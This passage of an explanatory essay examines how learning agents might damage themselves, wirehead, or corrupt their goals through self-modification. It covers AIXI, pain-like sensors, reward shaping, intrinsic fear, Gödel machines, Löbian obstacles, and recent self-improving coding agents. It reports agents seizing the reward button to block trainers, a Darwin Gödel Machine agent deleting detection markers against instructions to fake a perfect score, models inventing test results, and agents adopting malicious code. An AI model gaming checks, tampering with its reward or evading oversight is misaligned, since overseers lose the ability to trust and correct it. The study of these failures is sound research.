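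Abe Dillon, a commenter on the dialogue, replies that children also learn about danger from fallible teachers. He asks why AIXI should learn from reward alone, when parents can tell a child to look both ways before crossing a road. Another commenter says that only constant supervision has kept their own children from being maimed or killed. These replies show that AIXI's ignorance is ordinary, as the anonymous specialist had also argued, but AIXI would still get no warning about hazards its teachers had overlooked.

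Bensinger also objects that small, passing pains may not outweigh an imagined prize. If AIXI suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, it may jump to find out. Xia suggests punishments that grow without limit towards the edge. But AIXI's mixture contains programs that predict every computable pattern of punishment, and without an upper limit, an extremely unlikely program could control AIXI's decisions by predicting an enormous loss, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Xia then proposes a very large but finite punishment. Bensinger estimates that it might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, in which case avoiding it might dominate AIXI's behaviour.

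Dillon asks where the belief in the prize would come from. A program in which damage to the body lowers reward is shorter than one that lists fire, lava, acid and sharks but makes an exception for anvils, and AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the program that includes it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the program without it. When rewards have a fixed maximum, no prize can be large enough to make up for that difference.

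This is a good answer to the fear that AIXI would expect a reward it has no evidence for, but the simplest rule that fits the warnings may not be the one the designers intended. If every warning came from a heat sensor, "whatever heats the sensor hurts" is at least as short as "whatever damages the body hurts", and it gives AIXI no reason to expect pain from cutting a cold cable. Bensinger adds that every punishment AIXI has experienced so far has eventually stopped. AIXI may therefore expect the cliff to hurt but not to kill it, so the expected pain alone has to deter it.

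His last objection is that AIXI will learn to get around the trainer. It will notice that a punishment follows when somebody's hand moves towards the button, and will suspect that no punishment follows when nobody is there. If it can test this, it will discover that it was right. With enough experience, it will also discover that the best way to raise its reward is to seize the button and stop anyone from interfering.

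An automatic sensor, such as a thermometer, can replace a trainer and work day and night. Cole Wyeth, whose variant of AIXI learns from tampering with its hardware, defended such sensors when a reader objected that it would be hard to explain to AIXI what its body was. He replied that nobody needs to explain it, because anyone who builds the machine must connect its reward to something and can connect it to sensors in the body. AIXI would then receive pain signals long before it understood what they meant. But AIXI can also learn about the sensor. Instead of waiting for a trainer to leave, it can test what happens when the sensor stops working.

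### How much pain is enough?

Suppose the repair robot's rewards lie between 0 and 1, it earns 0.5 per step from its work, and its discount factor is 0.99. Working for ever is then worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. The robot has never opened its own casing. It assigns probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that opening it brings a reward of 1 at every later step, worth 100, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that opening it means death, worth 0. The expected value of opening the casing is $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0 = 60$, which is more than the 50 from working, so the robot opens it.

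Now the designers install a sensor that causes immediate pain when the casing opens, which subtracts 12 from the score. Opening the casing then scores 48, so the robot goes back to its pumps, although it still expects the prize and has learned nothing about death. But if it can cut the sensor's wire first, which subtracts only 1, opening the casing scores 59 and the sensor no longer protects the robot.

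| Situation | Working | Opening | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, belief in the prize 0.6 | 50 | 60 | Opens |
| Pain of 12 | 50 | 48 | Works |
| Pain of 12, but the robot cuts the sensor at a cost of 1 | 50 | 59 | Opens |
| No sensor, belief in the prize 0.05 | 50 | 5 | Works |
| Belief 0.6, no sensor, 1 subtracted from every reward | −50 | 0 | Opens |
| Belief 0.6, pain of 12, 1 subtracted from every reward | −50 | −12 | Opens |

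If $p$ is the robot's belief in the prize and $d$ is the pain, the robot leaves its casing alone when

$$100p - d < 50$$

A pain of 12 is therefore enough to deter the robot if it thinks the probability of getting the prize is below 0.62. If the robot is certain of the prize, the pain must be more than 50. Bensinger's estimate of the pain required, all the reward the robot could still earn, would be 100 here. That is twice what is needed for this robot, but it would also deter a robot whose work was worth nothing.

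Designers can make the sensor harder to disable, for example by having it send a constant "no damage" signal and programming the robot to treat silence as pain. Cutting the wire would then register as much pain as opening the casing. The robot would have to forge the signal instead, which takes more skill. In the sum, this raises the effort of getting round the sensor from 1 to some larger number, and the protection holds as long as that number stays above 10.

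Martin and colleagues showed that lowering every reward can make death attractive, and the last two rows of the table follow from that result. Pain can have the same effect without any change to the other rewards. If a sensor sticks after a minor injury and takes 0.6 off the reward at every step, work brings −0.1 per step, or −10 over the long run. Cutting the power cable is worth 0, so the robot would kill itself to escape the pain.

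The designers could prevent this by never letting the total reward fall below 0. But the sensor could then only withhold reward, and withholding it for a single step would have little effect. To deter a robot that assigns the prize a probability of 0.6, the sensor would have to hold the reward at 0 for 19 steps on the way to the casing. That delay would bring the prize's discounted value just below 50, but most harms can't be detected so far in advance.

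### Could a capable agent do without pain?

The robot in the table's fourth row has no sensor and behaves sensibly because its beliefs are realistic. Wyeth and one of his readers disagreed about how much this matters. Hutter had pointed out that people who believed in souls separate from their bodies survived. The reader replied that people have not solved the anvil problem without pain, since those who cannot feel it injure themselves. If human survival depends on pain, it does not show that some way of reasoning would keep an agent safe without pain.

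Wyeth answered that neither he nor Hutter had been thinking of people who don't feel pain. He agreed that including something like pain would be wise. If engineers left it out, they would have to keep the agent from damaging itself until it had learned enough to protect its own hardware. He thought that after that, a sufficiently intelligent agent that pursued its goal single-mindedly would not harm itself.

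The two positions are compatible because they apply at different stages of an agent's learning. Pain helps most early on, when the agent's best estimate of its chance of getting the prize may be 0.6. Once experience has lowered that estimate to 0.05, the pain of 12 does not change the agent's choice. It is hard to lower the estimate without opening the casing, so Wyeth wants engineers to demonstrate small, reversible kinds of damage first.

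His condition that the agent be single-minded also matters. The Carville patient with the mascara brush understood the risk but cared more about something else. A robot whose only goal is to repair pumps has no such competing interest, since it needs its body for every future repair. But designers often add one by rewarding an agent for curiosity so that it explores. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* warns that curiosity would combine badly with a complete absence of pain, because few things are as novel or unpredictable as the states an agent can reach by injuring itself.

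False beliefs can also lead an agent to damage itself despite pain if the expected reward is large enough. Another of Wyeth's readers mentioned early Christians, who felt pain like everyone else but could in principle reach heaven sooner by dying soon after baptism, before they sinned again. According to the reader, the Church had to declare suicide a sin, which attached a penalty to the shortcut itself. Xia's enormous punishment at the cliff edge would work the same way, and it would also depend on the agent believing in a penalty it had never seen anyone receive.

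### Pain that the agent gets back

Designers might hope to add pain without changing anything else about how the robot behaves. Adding rewards to guide an agent's learning is called *reward shaping*, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their rule gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

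$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over two steps, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ to $s_2$, the discounted extra reward is

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle state has cancelled out. After $n$ steps, the total is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. As long as the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. This amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form changes which policy is best in at least one task.

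If the designers give the closed casing a potential of 0 and the open casing a potential of −12, the robot loses 11.88 when it opens the casing. Closing it again gives a reward of 12, which is worth 11.88 when it comes one step later, so the robot recovers the whole loss. It recovers the same amount if it never closes the casing, because it receives 0.12 at every step it stays in the open state. Opening therefore still scores 60, and the robot opens its casing just as it would have without the sensor.

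For the theorem to cover a task that can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so that the refund arrives at the end. But a robot that dies right after opening its casing never receives the refund. This lowers the robot's sum by 11.88 with a probability of 0.4, so opening is worth about 55.2, which is still more than working.

Pain can still be useful when later reward offsets it. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes shaping as a way to speed up learning without altering the best policy, and treats it as one case of designers giving an agent a reward that differs from their own goals. A robot that feels a sting at the start of a bad move learns sooner that the move is bad, provided that its other rewards also make the move a bad one. The sting cannot correct a robot that expects to be better off with its casing open. Correcting that robot takes pain that leaves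 a lasting loss and can therefore change the best policy.

Rewarding an agent too much for retreating from danger creates a new problem. Xia's trainer rewards AIXI for backing away from the volcano. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes Tomasik on how this can go wrong, using an example from lecture notes by Lenhart Schubert in which an agent that enjoys returning to safety seeks out danger so that it can return. Suppose the repair robot loses 1 unit of reward when it approaches a hot pipe and gains 3 when it retreats. Each round trip then yields almost 2, while two steps of repair work yield about 1, so the robot would keep walking to and from the pipe instead of working.

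Some *homeostatic* agents, which try to keep quantities such as temperature or battery charge close to set values, use a reward very similar to refunded pain. In a common design, the agent's reward is the amount by which its distance from those values has fallen since the last step. If $D_t$ is that distance, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

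With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for being 12 units away from the set values is 0.12 for a single step and 12 for staying there forever. Such an agent has a good reason to recharge its battery or leave a hot room, but it faces almost no penalty for a brief, dangerous excursion if it expects to return to normal.

### Fear and reflexes in machines

Agents that learn with neural networks can also forget which actions are disastrous, a problem AIXI does not share because it never forgets. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It trains on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, new experiences gradually replace the records of it, and the network's estimates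 for the states that lead there begin to drift. Eventually the agent tries the disastrous action again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must periodically hit pedestrians to remember not to. A large penalty does not prevent the problem, because the record of the penalty is replaced too.

Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the algorithm saves the states that came just before it in a permanent store of dangerous states. Earlier states from the same run go into a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so it keeps seeing examples of danger however long ago they occurred. The main network then learns to predict the reward minus a penalty for fear. Apart from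 the discount, its target is

$$r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

Here $Q$ is the network's estimate of future reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. Lipton and colleagues call this a learned form of reward shaping, but the agent gets nothing back when it leaves the danger zone, so this kind of pain can change which policy is best. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task puts the agent in danger states at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, the fearful agent loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward.

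A repair robot with $\lambda = 12$ whose work takes it into danger 1% of the time loses at most 0.12 per step, out of the 0.5 it normally earns. At 5% the limit is 0.6, which is more than the robot earns, so the theorem's guarantee is not useful. This calculation quantifies Bensinger's complaint about the climbing rescuer. Pain reduces performance only slightly if the robot can do its job far from danger, but may make the job impossible if it can't.

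Lipton and colleagues tested the method on two small control problems and several Atari games, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe. On the small problems, the ordinary network kept returning to catastrophic states as long as it was learning, while the fearful one learned to avoid them indefinitely. Fear raised the score in Seaquest and Asteroids and also reduced the number of catastrophes in Asteroids. The largest improvement came in Freeway. When the fear radius was too small, the fear model gave a warning only in states where catastrophe was already inevitable, which did not seem to help.

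These results concern repeated mistakes. The fear model learns to recognize danger from catastrophes that have already happened, which works in an Atari game because the agent gets another life. The repair robot would have to learn from the destruction of other robots, or from accidents that its designers judged close enough to destruction to count. Someone also has to label the catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues assume that prior knowledge supplies the labels, so the model covers only the kinds of disaster that somebody has thought to include.

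*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also draws on animal fear, and studies how fear can benefit a learning agent. It builds on the idea of an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own model of the world instead of from its surroundings. It is modeled on the brain's safety system, in which memories of earlier encounters help set the level of fear and the frontal lobe can reduce it. The ability to reduce fear is useful when a fear is mistaken, but in an artificial agent it would also give the planning process some control over a signal meant to restrain it. Brand's volunteer with the motorcycle engine showed how a planner may use such control.

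A reflex avoids that problem because it bypasses the planner. Roboticists have built arms that pull back as soon as a contact becomes too forceful, much like a spinal reflex. The arm pulls back even if the robot believes there is a prize, because the reflex doesn't weigh the contact against anything else. But the reflex can only respond to what is happening now. The robot can open its casing slowly and gently without triggering the reflex, and a planner that knows the force threshold can deliberately stay below it.

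### Harms that a sensor can register

Reflexes and fear both depend on a signal that arrives before the damage is complete. Only some of the harms that threaten the repair robot produce such a signal.

| Harm | What a sensor could measure | Warning in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Temperature near the processor | Yes, the temperature usually rises gradually |
| Crushing | Pressure on the casing | Under a slow press, but not under a falling anvil |
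| Cutting the power cable | Voltage in the cable | No, the voltage drops as the robot stops |
| Taking over the reward wire | An open casing, or a tool near the wire | Only until the robot controls the wire |
| A faulty rewrite of the planning software | Changes in stored code | It shows that the code has changed, but not whether the change is harmful |

Better hardware can make some fatal cases survivable. With a small backup battery, the robot would keep running for a few minutes after cutting its main power cable, long enough to feel the loss as pain and reconnect the cable. Wyeth's engineers play a roughly similar role for AIXI.

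Wireheading is harder to punish because the pain is delivered through the reward signal. Once the robot holds the wire at full voltage, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, regardless of the damage sensors' output, so pain can deter it only before that point. A robot that understands its own wiring may be certain of receiving this reward, and by the calculation above, only a pain of more than 50 beforehand would stop it. The designers would also have to ensure that the robot lost more than 50 in reward by getting around the sensor.

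Pain-like sensors may not detect a bad edit to the robot's goals, because no part of the robot gets hotter when it deletes, for example, its routine for an older type of pump. Its designers could install a program that compares the stored code with a protected copy and causes pain at any difference, but this would punish the robot as severely for speeding up a search routine as for losing one. Xia suggests rewarding AIXI whenever it changes its hardware in a way that looks likely to be an upgrade. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn which changes look like upgrades to the people who control its reward. To punish harmful edits and permit useful ones, the sensor would have to predict the edited program's behavior before the program ran.

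## Can a change be checked before it takes effect?

No sensor can detect the loss of a pump routine, but a programmer can read or run the robot's new code before the robot adopts it. A software agent can also reason about its own code as a mathematical object, and can copy that code as often as it has room to. Designers can therefore require the agent to prove that a change will help, or to try the change on a copy first. Animals such as rats have neither option, because they cannot prove anything about their own nerves and have no spare body in which to test a change.

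### Proof before rewriting

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Two routines run side by side. One does the job, such as repairing pumps, by whatever method the designers supplied. The other, the *proof searcher*, writes candidate rewrites and looks for a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is})$$

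Here $u$ is expected utility, typically the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life.

A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the sources of reward, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The proof searcher can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, none of which can add an invalid step. When a proof ends in the inequality above, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace almost anything, including the proof searcher.

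The right-hand side includes the value of better rewrites the machine may find later, because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching for them. Suppose the repair robot has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step. It finds a routine that would earn 0.6 per step but would overwrite the proof searcher, so adopting it is worth 600. If the searcher would have found a routine earning 0.8 after another 100 steps, leaving the code alone is worth $100 \times 0.5 + 900 \times 0.8 = 770$. The inequality is false, so true axioms yield no proof of it, and the robot keeps searching. A version of the 0.6 routine that left the searcher running would be worth 780, and the robot could adopt it. Schmidhuber proves in general that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better by its own utility function than waiting for a later one.

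The inequality also protects the machine's goals. Before installing a new utility function that would yield enormous rewards, the machine would have to prove that the swap was worthwhile under its present one. This is current-goal evaluation with the added requirement of a proof. The expected utility of a change also includes the effects of later rewrites, so if a harmless-looking change would lead to a destructive one, the damage counts against the first change.

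### What the proof depends on

A valid proof from false axioms can lead to disaster. If the robot's wiring diagram lists the power cable as a spare, the robot may be able to prove that removing it saves weight and does no harm. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine would prove only that a result has a certain probability. Probabilistic proofs help with random faults, but not with an incorrect wiring diagram.

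Accurate axioms do not prevent wireheading either, because Schmidhuber's standard utility function adds up reward inputs. He describes a similar case in which the machine's best course is to stimulate its own pleasure centre for ever, as fast as possible, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but any robot that can reach its reward wire may be in one.

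Useful proofs are also hard to find. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must pass up some good rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that people could not prove those rewrites useful either. Search time is a more practical difficulty. His initial searcher tries proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of time that shrinks with its length. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets a share of $10^{-20}$. At a billion steps per second, a machine would take about 3,000 years to give that program a single step. An early rewrite might speed up the search, but the machine has to find it first. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems designers should supply at the start to make a practical machine.

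*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the more everyday example of adding a tool for running tests to a program that writes software. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove in advance whether the tool will help.

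Narrower proofs may be more realistic. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models is a reason to reconsider self-modifying systems, provided that every modification carries a proof. The robot's designers might require a proof that the rewritten code can never write to the memory holding the reward function, and use ordinary testing to check whether the robot repairs pumps any better.

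### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own reasoning

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out a problem that would remain even with unlimited search time. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. LessWrong's *tiling agents* frames the problem as one of trust. Each agent builds a similar or slightly better successor, which builds another, and the first agent needs grounds to believe that later ones will keep its goals.

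Suppose the robot acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe for the pumps. It wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is cleverer, a case that Fallenstein and Soares want such reasoning to cover in *Vingean Reflection*. But the robot knows that the successor will act only after proving from $T$ that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the robot must also be able to go from "$T$ proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe."

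Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks that step. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

A formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the robot can confirm that the successor's proof of an action's safety is reliable only if it could prove the action safe itself, in which case it hardly needs the successor's judgement.

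Adding the missing step as an axiom is worse. If the enlarged system could prove "if this system can prove that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 equals 1. It could then prove anything, including that cutting the power cable is safe.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence $S$, which amounts to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$". Suppose $T$ proves $S$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $S$, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic, and so $T$ proves $P$. Therefore, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$", it also proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$". This last sentence is $S$ itself, so $T$ has proved $S$, and $P$ follows.

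The obstacle applies to the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber expects it to be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes. But finding proofs sooner is valuable only if what the searcher proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying agent of this kind cannot affirm that even its existing reasoning is sound. Schmidhuber's guarantee still covers every rewrite the machine makes, but the machine may never find the proofs it needs for the most important rewrites.

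### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can prove that its successor's reasoning is sound if the successor uses weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each agent in the line can therefore prove strictly less than the one before. Designers could give the first agent a system of axioms that can prove the next system sound, which can do the same for the one after it, and so on for a hundred levels. The first agent and the 99 after it could then each approve a successor, but the last agent could not.

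*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent look for proofs but not act, while the first agent decides what to do with the proofs. The equivalent for a machine that edits itself might be a limit on which parts of its code it may rewrite. Both arrangements give up much of the benefit of self-modification. The paper also proposes replacing ordinary proof with a nonstandard notion of what an agent is entitled to assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like $S$, and offers two replacements that avoid this. An agent using either replacement has to give up some rule that is assumed in ordinary reasoning about knowledge.

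Designers could also stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic goal-preservation results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent cannot be certain that a modification is safe, and small risks add up. If each modification has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 modifications is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

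*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions how much this matters, since AI has succeeded by learning from statistics rather than by proving theorems. It adds that a proof about a goal in the outside world depends on the probabilities the agent assumed at the start. This is a fair objection to treating the Löbian obstacle as the main danger in present systems, none of which requires a proof before acting. But an agent that relies on evidence has a similar difficulty if it uses its own judgement to test that judgement.

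### Trying the change on a copy

Schmidhuber explains that a lone agent cannot use trial and error to choose between programs for running its life. A program's value depends on the reward it earns over that whole life, so the agent could test only one, and "afterwards life would be over". Testing programs on copies of the agent helps, because many copies can run at once and the failure of one does little harm. But each trial has to be short, so the designers must choose a measurement to stand in for everything that would happen later.

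An earlier method from Schmidhuber's group, the *success-story algorithm*, tests changes on the learner itself instead of on copies. It lets the learner modify itself, checks from time to time whether reward has come in faster since each modification, and undoes the modifications that have not brought an improvement. This could undo a bad rewrite of the planning software if the robot survived until the next check. It would not undo wireheading, because reward comes in much faster once the robot holds the wire. The learner also influences when the checks take place, so a bad modification could delay the check that would undo it.

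The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces proof with tests on copies. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. If it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

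After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had found more precise ways to edit files and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The gains carried over to another test, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot. Its code also worked with other language models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%.

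The archive also helped the agents improve. When Zhang and colleagues ran a version that kept only the latest working agent, a poor change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, the line of agents that led to the best one continued through two drops in score. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements, or only proven ones, would have ended that line.

### A perfect score without a repair

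In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up a report of passing test results without running the test. The researchers had the program record a marker each time an agent actually used a tool. A marker in text the model had written itself meant that the model had invented the result. An agent that used its tools every time and never invented a result scored 2.

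One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, in a lineage that had tried remedies such as deleting invented results. Another scored 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, which left the detector with nothing to detect but did not fix the fault. The agents could not see the detector's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of cheating happened more often when they could.

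This result can be explained without supposing that the agent wanted to deceive its makers. A change that hides the problem from the detector scores at least as well as one that fixes it and may be much easier to write, and the archive favours high scorers. The same would happen if the repair robot's designers tested its copies by the reward they received. A copy that had seized its reward wire would score highest, and the designers would install it. To avoid this, they would need to count working pumps themselves, with instruments the copy could not alter.

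Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated environments with time limits, and recorded every change so that they could inspect or reverse it. They found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also suggest that a self-improving system should include one part that the system cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. In their experiments, the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive was already fixed, mainly to save computing time, but they hope later versions will be able to edit that too.

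Other researchers have been making more of the system editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. These changes take effect during the task, which leaves little room to test them separately first. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by a measure of how productive its line of descendants is. Unlike a single score, this measure takes later generations into account, but it still relies on tests of coding ability, so a line of agents that cheated on those tests would look productive.

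### Agents that improve at the job and get worse at everything else

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined what happens to qualities that the tests leave out. They use *misevolution* to mean that an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm, and they looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and *workflow* (the sequence of steps it follows).

Shao and colleagues studied systems that set their own coding problems and trained on them. All of the systems scored worse on standard safety tests after training. These tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The training problems contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer also stopped avoiding fraudulent websites, which it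 had recognised before.

A change in memory could do similar damage without any training. In one experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and saved notes on strategies that had worked. When it was given those notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

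Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory recorded that a shortcut had worked. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcut tempting, so the figure measures how easily a bad record can mislead an agent, not how often agents would build up such a record on their own.

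To test tools, they gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task led the agent to write a tool, and the second was a situation in which using that tool carelessly would be dangerous. On average, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes it was sound but the agent used it without the checks that the new situation needed. Agents were even worse at screening other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious instructions in well-known public projects, the most careful of six models refused to adopt the altered projects only 7.28% of the time.

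The workflow experiment most resembles the robot's faulty rewrite. A search program improved an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judging it only by success on coding problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts and combined them, which looks harmless. But when the request was harmful, the combining step favored the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

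Simple remedies helped, though none of them solved the problem.

| Part that changed | Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Extra safety training afterwards | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Instruction to treat memories as reference only | Refusals of harmful requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools from outside | Instruction to assess safety before adopting | Refusals of malicious code (most careful model) | 7.28% | 69.0% |
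| Workflow | Instruction to consider safety when combining attempts | Refusals of harmful requests | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The largest improvement came from telling the agent to make a check it had not been making. Shao and colleagues propose scanning new tools automatically before an agent adopts them, and judging their safety again before each use in a new setting. They did not test the proposal, but this result supports it. In the repair workshop, a rewrite that has lost the routine for old pumps will pass a trial that includes only new ones. Adding old pumps to the trial takes little work, but somebody has to think of it first.

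### When goals drift without a rewrite

Ordinary learning may not provide a moment to check a change before it takes effect. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues describe two ways learning can alter what an agent pursues, even if the agent never decides to edit itself. In *motivation drift*, things that predict reward become rewarding themselves, as money does for people. The repair robot might come to value the click of the test bench. In *representation drift*, the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of it changes. A person who wants to protect pets will start protecting cows after deciding that cows are pets. An agent built to make diamonds may misapply its definition of a diamond once it learns what carbon atoms are made of.

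Each remedy tends to make another problem worse. Designers can prevent motivation drift by fixing the goal permanently, but then nothing else keeps the agent's behavior stable when its understanding of that goal changes. People have some protection because their values spread. Someone who helped the poor for religious reasons often continues after losing their faith, because they have come to value helping for its own sake. An agent whose values spread this way could also learn to value new pleasures in general, and then find wireheading attractive even when it judges it by its present goals. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which quick learned preferences guide the agent's thoughts, but the agent predicts the full consequences before serious actions such as editing its own motives. They present this as a possible design and report no experiment testing it.

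Regular testing can catch slow drift if designers keep a copy of the original agent and compare later versions with it. Suppose a robot refuses 80% of dangerous instructions, and each night's learning lowers this by 0.2 percentage points. A test with 400 instructions has a standard error of 2 points, so comparing each day's robot with the previous day's will almost never reveal the change. After 100 nights the rate has fallen to 60%, and comparing the robot with the original would make the drop obvious.

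### What a backup can restore

Copies are most useful when an experiment could destroy the agent. A simulated robot can cut its simulated power cable, and if the simulation is accurate, the real robot can learn from the result without damaging itself. If a real robot destroys itself, its designers can load a backup into a new body, but they must also keep a record of the accident outside the backup. The restored robot has only the memories it had when the copy was made, so without that record it will be just as curious about the cable as before.

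Rare failures are harder to find. A rewrite that wrecks the robot once in every 100 repairs has a 5% chance of passing 300 trial repairs without a failure ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A rewrite that wrecks it once in every 10,000 repairs has a 97% chance. Malicious code may also stay inactive during testing and run only when it receives a particular input.

Someone or something also has to decide to use the backup. A successor with altered goals would have no reason to restore the earlier version, so a person or program that the change has not affected has to make the decision.

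Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo the effects of what it has already done. Restoring the customer-service agent's memory from round 50 will stop it from handing out refunds, but the company has already paid the earlier ones. If a faulty tool has leaked private records, deleting the tool will not retrieve them. If the agent has shared the tool with other agents, or left a running copy of itself on another machine, its designers must find every copy, because restoring the original changes none of them.

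## What do present AI systems do when they can reach their own reward?

AIXI and most other agents in the theoretical literature pursue reward because their inventors defined them that way. Developers instead train a language model, first to predict text (*pretraining*) and then, through reinforcement learning, to give highly rated answers more often. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such training need not produce a system that pursues reward. If he is right, much of the theory of wireheading does not describe the systems people are building.

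### What reward does during training

Turner's essay concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more likely when it has led to more reward than usual. The simplest learner of this kind keeps an adjustable number for each action $a$ and chooses the action with a probability $\pi(a)$ proportional to the exponential of that number. On average, a round of training changes the number in proportion to

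$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

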